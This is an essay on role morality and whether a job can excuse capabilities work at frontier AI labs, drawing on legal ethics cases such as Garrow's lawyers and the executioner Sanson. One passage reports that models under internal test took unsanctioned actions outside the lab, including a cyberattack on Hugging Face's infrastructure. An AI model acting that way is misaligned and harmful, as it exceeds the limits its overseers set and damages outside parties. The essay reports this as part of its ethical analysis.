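# Role morality and the claim that a job can excuse harmful work at frontier AI labs

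## What people mean when they say "it was my job"

Role morality is the idea that holding a position in an institution can change what a person may do or must do. Judges, soldiers, lawyers and civil servants all do things at work that would be wrong if a passer-by did them, and philosophers have long argued, mostly about lawyers, over how far this can go. The argument now also matters at frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people who work there believe that these models could do enormous harm. If a friend asks how they can go on, they can answer that their job is to build the model and that others decide on deployment, which means making it available to customers or to the lab's own staff and systems. This answer, the builder's claim, can mean several things, and a person who accepts it in one sense may have good reason to reject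 it in another.

### Roles and what they permit

A role, such as trustee, defence lawyer or research engineer, is a position in an institution with its own duties and powers. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2006) gives the example of a trustee who manages money for a ward. She should look for the best investments for the ward, regardless of how they affect the value of her own portfolio. Someone giving a friend a tip over lunch has no such duty. Pogge thinks important social purposes are better served when people in certain roles disregard considerations that would otherwise weigh heavily, and attend to others that they could otherwise neglect.

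The trustee's role mostly gives her an extra duty. The builder's claim, in its most ambitious form, requires a role permission, which is harder to establish. A role permission is a moral permission to do what would otherwise be wrong, which a person has only because of her role. The standard example comes from New York State in 1973. Robert Garrow, awaiting trial for murder, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed two other teenagers and described where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went into the woods, saw the bodies, and kept the secret for months while the victims' parents begged Armani for information. Prosecutors charged Belge with failing to report a dead body, but the judge dismissed the charge and praised him. In *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, Russell (2025) thinks that the lawyers were obliged to keep silent, though he finds the case hard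 and reports that a victim's parent was horrified to learn that law schools teach it as a model of integrity.

If Armani had a defence for seeing the bodies and letting the parents go on searching, it came from being Garrow's lawyer. A drinking companion of Garrow's who did the same would have had none. But the lawyer's permission has limits. Russell notes that the American Bar Association's current rules make an exception to confidentiality for preventing reasonably certain death or serious injury. Garrow's victims were already dead, whereas the builder's claim concerns harm that has not happened yet. Pogge would set a different limit, because he doubts that a lawyer may do for a client what it would be wrong for the client to do for himself. Applied to companies, that limit would mean that a lab can never give an engineer a permission the lab itself lacks.

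How a role could have this effect is disputed, and Russell sorts the answers into models. On the balancing model, a role only adds reasons to be weighed, and its holder must still do whatever is best all things considered. On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own code, and outside considerations don't count. Russell defends a filtering model, on which a role screens out some considerations and leaves the rest in force. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take a tradesman's van. Jeremy grants that his friend's objections may be sound but holds that it is not for him to decide. If the officer told him to torture the tradesman, however, he should refuse. A lab employee who says "others decide deployment" is reasoning as Jeremy does about the van. This reasoning carries little weight by itself on the balancing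 model, but it could carry a good deal on the filtering model, provided that the institution has legitimacy (a moral right to make decisions that others must accept or may rely on) and that the harm in question is among the things the role screens out.

Teachers of business ethics also use "role morality" to mean something quite different. *Role Morality*, a teaching resource from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, treats it as a bias, the tendency to switch moral standards when switching roles. The habit may well be common, but a survey finding that most engineers think this way would not show that they are right to. The builder's claim depends on the philosophical view that a role's duties and permissions really can differ from those that apply to people in general.

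A contribution, in the sense used here, is work that helps bring about a harm that others complete or decide on. A locksmith who cuts a key for a customer she suspects of planning a burglary contributes to the burglary, though someone else opens the door. Whether a contribution is wrong depends on factors such as what the contributor knew and how much difference she made. Nobody in the argument about AI labs needs to hold that every contribution to a harm is wrong.

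### The work of a frontier lab, and one engineer in it

Making a model starts with pretraining, in which researchers and engineers train it to predict an enormous body of text and other data. Much of its knowledge and raw ability comes from this stage. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant or agent through worked examples, ratings and practice on tasks. This stage also includes decisions about how the model should behave. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. Infrastructure teams keep the chips, networks and training software running. Evaluation and safety teams test what a model can do, look for ways to control it, and write the reports that accompany a release. Product teams build the applications and interfaces that customers pay for.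 Leadership allocates money and computing power, sets the schedule and is responsible for release decisions, which follow procedures that vary from lab to lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares, its chief executive and president, both co-founders, sit on the board, and a separate trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors.

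Suppose an engineer on the pretraining team improves the data and training methods so that the same computing power yields a more capable model. This is capabilities work, meaning work that makes models able to do more. She thinks the next model may cause serious harm, perhaps by helping people attack computer systems or by acting outside anyone's control. She has no vote on its release. She does her part well and relies on the people whose job is to make that decision. Whether her job excuses her work may depend on how much she knows about how they decide and how hard it would be for her to leave, which the example leaves open.

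She is invented, but Jacob Coxon's case is similar. He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to his resignation post, which the blogger Antonin reproduces in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026). Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Magazine interview, reports that the work at first felt to him much like other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to other people. By the end, it reports, he was frightened of the models his employer was about to train, and a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year convinced him to leave. As he remembers it, some people in that conversation no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. He resigned in September 2026. Coxon began with something close to the builder's claim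 and gave it up, it seems partly because he lost confidence in the people who would have to make the decisions.

Huxiu also reports his recollection that Anthropic staff would readily change roles for the mission, even to lower-status work that interested them less. An engineer who can change roles that easily has less basis for saying "it was my job" than a defence lawyer whose client is on trial.

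### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says "it was my job" may only be explaining what they did. Pogge (2010) observes that an explanation of an action may justify it, excuse it, give a reason to forgive it, or do none of these things. A defence can also succeed without clearing the person who makes it. Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both exculpate, whereas diplomatic immunity only protects the diplomat from the court, and the diplomat may still be guilty. An engineer who replies that her work is legal and within her contract may have shown only that she has a similar kind of immunity.

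A case from outside AI helps separate the things a builder might mean by "it was my job." Ethics Unwrapped describes an engineer whose superiors ordered him to sign fraudulent safety tests on the brakes of a fighter plane. He lamented that he had always believed in integrity but had two sons to put through school. He signed, which put pilots in danger.

Suppose first that his job is meant as a justification, a reason why signing was not wrong, all things considered. Then someone has to show that a test engineer's work properly includes signing false reports, and that the institution that defines the job that way does enough good to warrant it. The legal philosopher David Luban has set out the steps such an argument needs. It is hard to see how anyone could complete them here, because test engineers exist so that pilots can trust the brakes. Garrow's lawyers had a better argument, since there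 is some reason for a system of criminal trials to let defendants speak freely to counsel.

An excuse admits that the act was wrong but gives a reason to blame the person less, or not at all. The evidence for it is in his own circumstances: what he knew, what he could have found out, and what would have happened if he had refused. The merits of his employer hardly matter. The brake engineer knew that the tests were false, so he cannot plead ignorance. The risk to his income counts for something, though perhaps not much compared with the lives of pilots.

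Philosophers disagree about how sharp the line is between excuse and justification. On the classical view, an excused person did wrong but was not at fault. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues that the usual excuses of ignorance, duress and compulsion bear directly on whether the act was permissible. *Excuse, justification and collapse* takes up the worry that any excuse might be recast as a justification, and offers little hope of settling the matter within morality. If that is right, a grave enough threat might have made it permissible to sign. The two defences would still rest on different facts, so one based on a threat would lapse when the threat did, while one based on the role would last as long as the person held the job. A justification can also help someone decide whether to go in to work, but an excuse gives her little guidance, because counting on it in advance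 means admitting that she is about to do something wrong.

The builder's claim can also be read as transferring responsibility for the harm to whoever decides on release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes holding people responsible, to a first approximation, as responding to them in ways made appropriate by the judgement that they are responsible, usually illustrated by blame. An engineer can claim that those responses should be directed at someone else without defending the release, and she might even think the release is a disgrace.

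On this reading, the important facts are about the other people involved. The brake engineer could say that his superiors gave the order, and they are certainly much to blame, but that does not reduce his own blame. His signature also hid the test results from anyone who later needed them to decide whether the plane was fit to fly. If he had instead reported honestly that the brakes failed, and his superiors had shipped them anyway, responsibility for the danger would seem to be much more theirs, even though he would have done the same job for the same firm and the same brakes would be on the plane.

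Russell describes a case in which leaving the decision to others seems to work. In 2007 Linda Keen, Canada's nuclear safety regulator, kept a reactor shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators, although the reactor made medical isotopes that hospitals badly needed. She held that it was up to Parliament to weigh the shortage against the danger, and Parliament overruled her. Russell thinks she was right to stick to her mandate, but adds that he might judge the case differently if lawmakers had been unable to act quickly. Keen could leave the question to people who knew what was at stake and had the authority and time to settle it. She had also done her part by insisting on safety.

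The pretraining engineer's three possible defences depend on different things. A justification depends on the lab and whether its division of work deserves her compliance. An excuse depends on facts about her, and it counts against her that she already suspects the danger. A transfer depends on who decides, what they learn from people like her, and whether the harm could happen before they decide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. An engineer who relies on others to decide soundly about release to customers is relying on a check that would come too late to prevent harms of that sort.

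### Whether the work is wrong to begin with

These defences are needed only if the engineer's contribution would be wrong without the role, and many people deny that it would be. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball rejects the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. If he is right, the gravest charge against the engineer fails, but lesser ones may remain. For example, Pamela Mishkin, who once led economic research at OpenAI, told New York Magazine, according to Huxiu, that she expects a hard and painful transition for people's work. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that making models safer inherently conflicts with making them more capable. Anthropic gives its public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

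People who agree that the work is dangerous can still disagree about whether to do it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent. But he stayed, and in a passage Antonin quotes, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who share that fear may conclude that a careful lab at the front does more good than harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, heard a version of that argument for years, which was to gain power now and use it well later. Huxiu reports that he came to describe it as a moral debt.

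The argument about competitors, whether or not it is sound, does not depend on anyone's role. If it justifies building the model, it does so equally for an investor, for an outsider who sends the lab a better training method unasked, and for the engineer on the payroll. Her job can make a moral difference only if the outsider would be acting wrongly. Suppose he would be, and that she makes the same contribution with the same suspicions about where it will lead. If she says it was her job, she has to explain why being employed to make that contribution makes her case different from his.

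## How an institution might justify an act done in a role

Her most promising explanation starts with the institution that employs her. Unlike the outsider who sends in a better training method on his own account, she has a role in an organisation that, if it is well run, has assigned other people to manage the danger. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for judges and lawyers, and the fullest version has several steps, any of which can fail.

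### The judge and the legislator

John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular act within it. By a practice he meant an activity whose rules define offices, moves, penalties and defences, such as a trial or a game. He imagined a boy asking his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people jail one another at all, the father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones. A legislator deciding whether to have prisons should think about their effects on society, while a judge should think about what the defendant did. If she jailed an innocent man to calm the public, she couldn't defend herself by pointing out that prisons exist for the public's benefit.

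Rawls thought promises worked the same way. People gain from a practice in which whoever makes a promise gives up the option of deciding later, on the merits, whether to keep it. Someone who breaks a promise and says only that breaking it was best on the whole hasn't understood what promising is. They can still argue that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, since any sensible version of the practice allows that defence.

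This shows how a role could exclude a consideration from its holder's decisions without implying that the consideration is unimportant. The people who designed the role have already taken it into account or have given it to someone else. It also suggests a limit, because a well-designed practice would probably let an engineer refuse if she expected a catastrophe rather than a modest harm.

Rawls also had a way to stop this kind of argument from justifying too much. E. F. Carritt, a critic of utilitarianism, had objected that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if that would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls answered by describing the institution that would have to authorise the hanging, which he called "telishment". Its officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think this would serve society. If that power is written down as a public rule, it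 is obvious that nobody can check the officials or tell whether a convict did anything. The builder's claim can be tested the same way. Its defender should be willing to write out the rule that engineers may build systems they believe to be dangerous because certain named people will decide about release, and then defend a lab that runs on it. There may be a decent defence, since a lab in which every engineer held a veto could hardly plan anything.

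But Rawls's argument is strongest for acts that exist only inside a practice. People can throw a ball or swing a bat anywhere, but they can steal a base only in a game of baseball, and a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion must be joking. Approving a release is like stealing a base, because only someone who holds the office can do it. Improving a training method is more like throwing a ball, because an outsider could do it with the same effect on the model. Rawls himself suspected that practices define relatively few of the acts that matter morally. He also warned against concluding that people should accept their society's practices, which they can criticise as radically as they like. So the engineer can use the form of his argument, but she needs a further reason to think that her lab's practice deserves her cooperation.

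### Roles that people could accept on reflection

Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) offers a test for roles. For Hardimon, a role obligation is a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. Its content comes from the role's function, and its force comes from the role. People who freely take a job accept its duties as a package, without having agreed to each one. People are born into other roles, such as daughter or citizen, and Hardimon thinks these can bind them too, provided that the role is reflectively acceptable. To test this, a person steps back from the role in thought and asks whether people ought to occupy it. An overseer on a slave plantation had well-defined duties, but his role fails the test even if he took pride in them.

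Hardimon developed the test mainly for unchosen roles, but it is natural to apply it also to jobs, including one the engineer freely accepted. Whether her role passes depends a good deal on how she describes it. "Research engineer" passes easily. Many people would balk at the same job if it were described as "person who makes a system more capable while suspecting that it will cause serious harm, and who leaves the harm to others." She should presumably use the fuller description, since the test is supposed to identify roles that seem acceptable until they are examined closely.

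Even if a role passes Hardimon's test, it gives her only an obligation, which other obligations may outweigh. She may have a duty to do her work well and also a duty not to endanger strangers, and the test does not determine which should take priority. To decide that, she needs some account of how strong the role's obligations are.

### Luban's four steps

David Luban offered one in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He called it the fourfold root of sufficient reasoning, after a title of Schopenhauer's. Starting from the act and working upwards, someone who appeals to a role to justify what would otherwise be wrong must show that:

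1. a role obligation requires the act;
2. the obligation is essential to the role;
3. the institution needs the role;
4. the institution does enough moral good to justify it.

In *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, Wasserman (1990) details Luban's own example of a logistics officer for a famine charity. She needs trucks to get food to a remote village, and only a powerful local boss can supply them. She overhears him sending someone to kill a man that night. The boss finds out and tells her that if the man escapes, she will get no trucks. If she keeps silent, she can say that silence was the only way to get the trucks, that getting transport is her job, that the charity can't feed anyone without someone in that job, and that the food will save many innocent lives. Luban thinks this justification could outweigh what she owes the victim.

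Luban then imagines an anthropologist in the same village who must keep the same silence or lose her research project. Her silence may be just as necessary to her work, and her work just as necessary to the research team, but Luban denies that a gain in anthropological knowledge could outweigh a man's life. The two women would do the same thing for reasons of the same form, and their cases differ only in the value of what their institutions achieve.

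Wasserman says that such a justification is only as strong as its weakest link. Only the good that the institution does can justify the act, and it can do so only through the steps in between. If the charity could easily have hired trucks elsewhere, the lives it saves would not excuse the officer's silence, however many there were. Doubts can also add up. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of the four steps, and her doubts are independent of one another, she should be only about 41 per cent sure that the whole argument holds.

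An act that passes all four steps may still be unjustified, because Luban weighs the result against ordinary morality. He rejects the older view that a good role relieves its holder of thinking about the morality of each act, which he traces to the British idealist F. H. Bradley and calls "my station and its duties". He argues that only a prig or a monster could keep that up. Luban's role-holder weighs the reasons built into the role against the reasons for breaking it, case by case. This is close to what Russell calls the balancing model, with the institution's good as one of the things weighed. Edmundson (1990), in *Lawyers' Justice*, thinks that by the end of the book a lawyer's role counts for almost nothing when it conflicts with morality. That seems right about most civil practice, though much less so about criminal defence. Luban has never treated the four steps as a formula. Luban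 (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, calls them a schematic picture of how to deliberate and expects real moral life to involve more than it captures.

### A murder defence and an unpaid debt

Luban applies the four steps to Robert Garrow's lawyers. Their duty of confidentiality required them to keep quiet about the bodies. Defence lawyers need that duty because clients who fear disclosure won't tell them what they need to know. Criminal trials in an adversary system, where each side has its own advocate, need zealous defence lawyers. The system protects individuals against a state that could otherwise crush them, and Luban thinks this protection is well worth having even if some of the truth stays hidden. He also argues from human dignity. A defendant has a right not to incriminate himself and a right to a lawyer's help, and if his lawyer could pass on what he said, he would have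 to give up one right to use the other.

In one of Luban's civil cases, summarised by Edmundson, a wealthy man owed five thousand dollars to an old friend who had once worked for him. His lawyer got him out of paying by pleading the statute of limitations, which bars old claims. The lower steps of the justification look about as sound here as in Garrow's case. Raising the defence was part of serving the client, lawyers in an adversary system are there to serve clients, and the system couldn't run without them. The top step, which justifies the system itself, is weaker. Luban concludes that the best to be said for adversary justice in ordinary civil cases is that nobody has shown another system to be better and that changing it would have serious drawbacks. That is enough reason to keep the system, but not to permit a serious wrong in its service. The lawyer should have put morality ahead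 of his role. Presumably so should another lawyer on Luban's list, who learned while defending an injury claim that the plaintiff had a life-threatening aneurysm and didn't tell him.

Luban uses criminal and civil practice as models, but his division is really between strong and weak parties. Ellmann (1990) explains in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy* that Luban would allow full zeal to a refrigerator buyer's lawyer against a large finance company, but would restrain the defence in rape trials because he counts the victim among the powerless. A lawyer for a powerful company gets the least support from Luban's argument. This matters when applying the argument to a technology company, because the case for zealous criminal defence drew its strength from protecting weak individuals against powerful institutions.

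Edmundson thinks Luban undervalues civil justice. He argues that civil suits keep people from settling disputes by force, partly by letting each side feel that its lawyer fought as hard as it would have. If he is right, the civil lawyer's institution does more good than Luban allows, and so justifies more of what she does in her role. The two disagree about what courts achieve, but both could accept the four steps.

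Wasserman's criticism goes deeper. In the famine case, the officer's silence secures the trucks, but a single breach of the rule Garrow's lawyers kept would hardly have weakened criminal defence in New York. The lawyers might have tipped off the police without Garrow or anyone else finding out. Luban himself concedes that one violation makes little difference unless violations become common. So the good of the institution justifies having the rule, but Wasserman finds it hard to see how it justifies following the rule when doing so does more harm than good. He concludes that the four steps suit a legislator designing a role much better than the person in it. He notes that Rawls never explained why a practice justified by its results should create duties that hold regardless of results.

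One reply, which may be incomplete, is that clients will stop confiding if they know lawyers decide case by case whether to keep a confidence, even if they never catch a lawyer breaking one. Lawyers also misjudge, especially under pressure, and a firm rule protects against that. Wasserman accepts that lawyers misjudge, but answers that a lawyer who has reminded herself of this must still decide what to do.

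### What the engineer would have to show

Each of Luban's steps depends on facts about the pretraining engineer and her lab. She would first need to show that her job required her to improve the training methods. That depends on what her manager asked for and whether she could have turned the project down or changed roles, as Coxon remembers Anthropic staff readily doing. If the improvement was her own idea and she pursued it because it interested her, her role may have allowed it without requiring it.

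Another question is whether the obligation is essential to the role. A pretraining engineer clearly has to try to make training work well, but it is much less clear that she has to do so unconditionally. It would help to know what happens when engineers report signs of danger or decline to work on a particular training run, and whether the team can still function.

Whether the lab needs her role depends on which good is supposed to justify the lab. If the good is new medicines, it depends on whether they require a more capable general model or could come from existing ones. If it is research on making advanced AI safe, it depends on how much of that research can only be done on the next model. A role can be essential to the company's revenue but unnecessary for that good.

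Finally, she would have to show that the lab does enough good. She would need evidence of its benefits and harms, compared with what would probably happen if it didn't exist or worked differently. She would also need some reason to think that the lab has the standing to assign such roles at all. A statement of purpose in a company's charter is evidence of what the founders wanted, but it doesn't show that the lab achieves it.

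All of this would then have to be weighed against the danger, and Wasserman's point about single acts applies here too. If a colleague would have found the same improvement a month later, her work adds little to either the good the lab does or the harm. She has to treat herself as equally replaceable when she counts the benefits and when she counts the harm.

### Whether roles add anything to ordinary morality

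Some philosophers reject the idea of a separate role morality because they think roles only create circumstances to which ordinary morality applies. Judith Andre argued this in *Role Morality as a Complex Instance of Ordinary Morality* (1991). In a passage that Wasserman quotes from an earlier draft, she points out that people can ask what they owe their children without first asking whether the family is a good institution. Even if it isn't, the children still depend on their parents, and that dependence is enough to create duties.

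Wasserman explains the conduct of Garrow's lawyers similarly. If they got him to talk by promising to keep his secrets, the promise bound them, and they did not need to show that the adversary system is good. In *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980), Alan Goldman calls a role "strongly differentiated" if its holder must give certain values more weight than ordinary morality would give them in the same situation. Goldman thought that judges might have such a role, since they must often apply laws they dislike, but doubted that most other professionals do.

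On the other side, Tim Dare argues in *Roles All the Way Down* (2019) that roles are themselves a source of moral obligation. He draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that social rules arise when members of a group regularly behave in a certain way and come to share the attitude that they ought to. The legal scholar Bradley Wendel treats lawyers' ethics as an independent domain that takes its norms from the legal system. Luban replies that this would let lawyers' moral accountability disappear, and he cites the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's objection that playing by one set of rules doesn't cancel the others. Moreau's *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations* (2023) questions the view that the basic moral duties are the ones people owe each other simply as persons, which is the view that makes roles look odd.

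For much of working life it makes no difference who is right. A nurse should look after her patients whether the duty comes from her role or from the fact that they are ill and relying on her. It matters when someone claims a permission to do harm. If Andre is right, the engineer needs a reason that would count for anybody, such as a promise, people who depend on her, or good evidence that someone else is dealing with the danger. The outsider with the better training method would have the same permission if he had the same reasons. A promise to her employer won't justify much, since promising to do something wrong doesn't usually make it right.

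On Dare's view, her job is more likely to matter in itself, but her justification depends on what people in her line of work actually expect of each other. Defence lawyers have had a long time to establish that they don't answer for their clients' guilt. Frontier labs are new, and some of their researchers have resigned over whether the people who build a model may leave decisions about its release to others, so it is doubtful that any such norm is established there. Even if it were, she would still need a reason to think that the people at risk, who had no part in making the norm, should accept it.

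Andre's view also draws attention to the engineer's decision to take the job. Wasserman suggests that a civil lawyer who has drawn out a client's damaging secrets may have to keep them, but perhaps should never have asked for them, because civil practice isn't valuable enough to justify getting into that position. Similarly, an engineer whose colleagues are counting on her to finish a training run may owe them something, even if she was wrong to let them count on her.

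## The case that roles cannot create permissions to harm

Luban's four steps allow a good enough institution to justify harm that people do in its service. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Arthur Applbaum (2000) thinks institutions can do this much less often than professionals suppose. In his view an institution "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" by setting up a role, so an act that would be wrong without the role is usually still wrong with it. He writes about adversaries, people who act for one party by acting against another, such as litigators, campaign strategists and competing businesses. A research engineer isn't obviously an adversary, though her employer is. But when their work requires them to hurt someone, people in almost any job use the defences he collects.

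Applbaum illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone cheats for personal gain. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat won't repay a loan from Avarice. In neighbouring Roland, nobody pursues his own advantage. Each citizen appoints a trustee to do it for him and serves as a trustee for someone else. People in Roland still sell worthless paintings, poison their neighbours and refuse to repay debts, but they do it for clients and take pride in their virtue. Their victims are no better off than Badland's. This raises what Applbaum calls the problem of hired hands, which is how anyone could have a duty to do for a client what would be wrong to do for herself. Her promise to the client can't be enough to create that duty, since a contract killer has promised too.

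### The executioner of Paris

His main example, which he first wrote about in *Professional Detachment* (1995), is Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson kept the job during the Revolution, when he guillotined the king and then members of each defeated faction in turn. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26* (2012), lecture notes on the essay, he often executed his former superiors, and nobody threatened to prosecute him for it. He thought of himself as a professional, with high standards that other executioners were best placed to judge.

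Applbaum imagines an argument between Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier, who regards him as a murderer. When Mercier objects that Sanson kills for money, Sanson replies that lawyers, doctors and soldiers are paid too. He then appeals to a division of labour in which the court decides who dies and the executioner carries out the sentence. If he let his own opinion interfere, he says, he would be replacing the law with something arbitrary. Mercier answers that the law may require executions but doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson finds it incoherent to approve of the punishment and condemn the man who inflicts it. Mercier is untroubled by this and says that if capital punishment turns men into killers, that is a reason to oppose it.

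Mercier also complains that Sanson will kill for any boss. Sanson denies that he is a mere instrument. He says he serves public order, which depends on the state's monopoly on violence, and that he would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its orders no longer served that end. Until then he will execute even an innocent man, provided an authorised court has condemned him. He says many citizens would gladly have killed Robespierre, but only he could *execute* him. He also says he cannot refuse the sentences he disagrees with, because he would then be killing only the people he personally condemned, which would make him an assassin.

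This defence has some force, and it bothers Applbaum that lawyers and civil servants defend themselves in much the same way. Sanson could have offered it under the king and under every government that followed, including during the Terror. His professional standards covered how to behead people and whose orders to take, but not how to distinguish a court that deserved his services from one that didn't. Applbaum defends a view he calls practice positivism, according to which the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be and need not have any moral content. There can therefore be jobs that a person can do well only by being bad, so showing that she did her job well is not enough to show that she should have done it.

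Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer whose trial Hannah Arendt described. Arendt thought Eichmann's official jargon helped keep him from seeing anything from another person's standpoint. Sanson knew what the blade did, and other people kept asking him to explain himself. He had thought through his detachment, so he is a better comparison for an engineer who already suspects her work is dangerous.

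His point about refusals doesn't transfer to her very well. A condemned prisoner has a claim to have the court settle his fate and not the executioner's private opinion. Nobody has a similar claim that an engineer set aside her opinion of a model. If she worked only on models she thought safe, she would be more answerable for those models, but she would wrong no one by it. She might do better to copy his willingness to resign. He could say what would make him stop, and an engineer who relies on others to decide about release could do the same, preferably in advance. (If the Terror didn't reach Sanson's threshold, he had presumably set it too high.)

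### Whether a new description changes the act

Sanson's distinction between killing Robespierre and executing him is an example of what Applbaum calls redescription. The argument relies on Rawls's point that some acts, like stealing a base, exist only inside a practice. The inference is that anyone judging such an act has to use the practice's rules. On this view, a litigator who leads a jury to believe something false is advocating, not lying. Asking how his role permits an act that would otherwise be wrong would be a mistake, because the act could not exist outside the practice.

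Applbaum rejects the inference because the older descriptions remain true. A ballplayer who hits a home run through a nearby window has also broken a window. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, apply this to lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. The manufacturer's lawyers asked the women how often they had anal sex, how they wiped themselves and who their other sexual partners had been. The lawyers argued that the answers might reveal another cause of infection, and the judge allowed the questions. They were gathering evidence for a defence, but they were also humiliating injured women, many of whom dropped their claims as a result, as the company had hoped.

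Professional rules can also relabel acts. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to engage in dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation, but this doesn't refute the charge that lawyers lie for a living. Applbaum (1998) notes in *Are Lawyers Liars?* that, under the rules' own commentary, a negotiator's statements about what something is worth, or what his client would settle for, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore misstate these things without breaking the rule against false statements. Applbaum asks why, in that case, anyone bothers to make such statements. The rules define dishonesty more narrowly than ordinary people do, which doesn't make the acts they leave out any more honest.

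The obvious reply is that some acts exist only within practices, and that this makes a moral difference. A judge who sends a thief to prison for five years does something that no private citizen can do. "She had a man locked in a cell" is true but leaves out nearly everything that matters. The philosopher John Searle, whose work Applbaum discusses, didn't deny that someone could describe a trial without mentioning its rules, but he thought the description would be inadequate. Luban and Wendel distinguish using a knife in a street fight from using one in an operating theatre, where we call it surgery.

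The surgeon's cut is permissible because the patient agreed to it and the surgeon has good reason to think it will help, not because it is called surgery. Likewise, the thief's sentence is permissible because he had a trial, with evidence against him and a chance to answer it. A judge who condemns prisoners after a sham trial also formally passes sentence, but she wrongs them. So a practice can make an act permissible by changing the facts that bear on it, and people outside the practice can check whether it has.

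Suppose the pretraining engineer says, "I do research, I do not release products." She does do research, but she is also making a model more capable while suspecting that it will cause serious harm, and calling the work research doesn't change that. If research deserves special latitude, she has to identify the feature of research that justifies it and show that her own work has that feature.

The engineer is doing more than relabelling her work, though, when she says she doesn't release products. A litigator who calls his deception advocacy still deceives, but the engineer doesn't release the model under any description. Someone else has to act before a customer can use it. Applbaum's argument doesn't refute her statement, but it does rule out the conclusion that she had no part in what followed, because she helped make the model that others released. How far their decision reduces her responsibility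 is a separate question.

### The rules of the game, consent and fair play

Someone who gives up on renaming the act may argue instead that the rules of the game allow it. Applbaum imagines a campaign strategist who smears a rival candidate by distorting her record. The strategist may be right that the rules of politics permit this, in which case nobody will penalise him. But that doesn't show he did nothing wrong to the rival or to the voters he deceived, because the people who wrote the rules may have allowed smears for a practical reason, such as the difficulty of policing them.

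He might add that everyone knows politics is like this. Applbaum warns against treating what people expect as what they have agreed to. Consent would be a real defence, since a boxer who steps into the ring can't complain about being hit. But Applbaum thinks consent is much rarer than adversaries claim. People sometimes sign a waiver, but more often their agreement is at best implied by their taking part, which is weak evidence of consent when their alternatives are poor. His example is a buyer who needs a used car and fully expects the dealer to deceive him about its defects, which doesn't give the dealer a right to do so.

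Labs can point to real consent from some of the people their work affects. Rival labs chose to compete, and an investor who reads a list of risks and buys the shares anyway has accepted some risk. But the engineer is worried about people such as patients whose hospital loses its computers to an attack that a model made easier. Some of them will never have used the model. It is good for a lab to warn the public about such dangers, but people don't consent to them by hearing the warning.

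Applbaum thinks fair play is the most promising of these arguments. Philosophers normally use the principle to explain why someone who willingly benefits from a cooperative scheme has a duty to carry her share of its burdens. Applbaum uses it to explain a permission. Roughly, a person who gladly profits from a game in which others put up with hard tactics has no fair complaint when someone uses the same tactics on her. A poker player who enjoys bluffing isn't wronged when another player bluffs. Applbaum accepts that this can justify some deceptive, coercive and even violent practices under strict conditions, though it doesn't justify the strategist's smears.

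Tosi's *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* treats fair play as similar to consent, in that both give people special obligations and rights as a result of their interactions. If that is right, fair play covers only those who have joined in. Frontier labs willingly profit from a market in which each can undercut the others and hire away their researchers, so none can complain when it happens to them. But people don't take on a scheme's burdens just by receiving something good from it. It would be odd if a patient who took a cheaper drug thereby accepted a share in the risk of a catastrophe. So a defender can't show that nearly everyone has joined in by pointing out that nearly everyone will benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover.

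### Good results from everyone's narrow aims

Adversaries also appeal to the whole system. They argue that when each person pursues a narrow aim, the results balance out well, as markets or courtrooms are supposed to show. They conclude that each person may pursue that aim even by means that would ordinarily be wrong.

Applbaum points out that this argument comes in stronger and weaker forms. Some enthusiasts for markets claim without qualification that narrow aims produce better results than broad ones. Defenders of soldiers and lawyers tend to say only that if some people fight for a side, it is best that all do, though it might be better still if nobody did. On Applbaum's reading, James Madison claimed even less for the American constitution, which was meant to absorb the damage partisans do. The argument about competitors at frontier labs resembles the case for soldiers, since someone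 can accept it and still think it would be best for everyone to stop.

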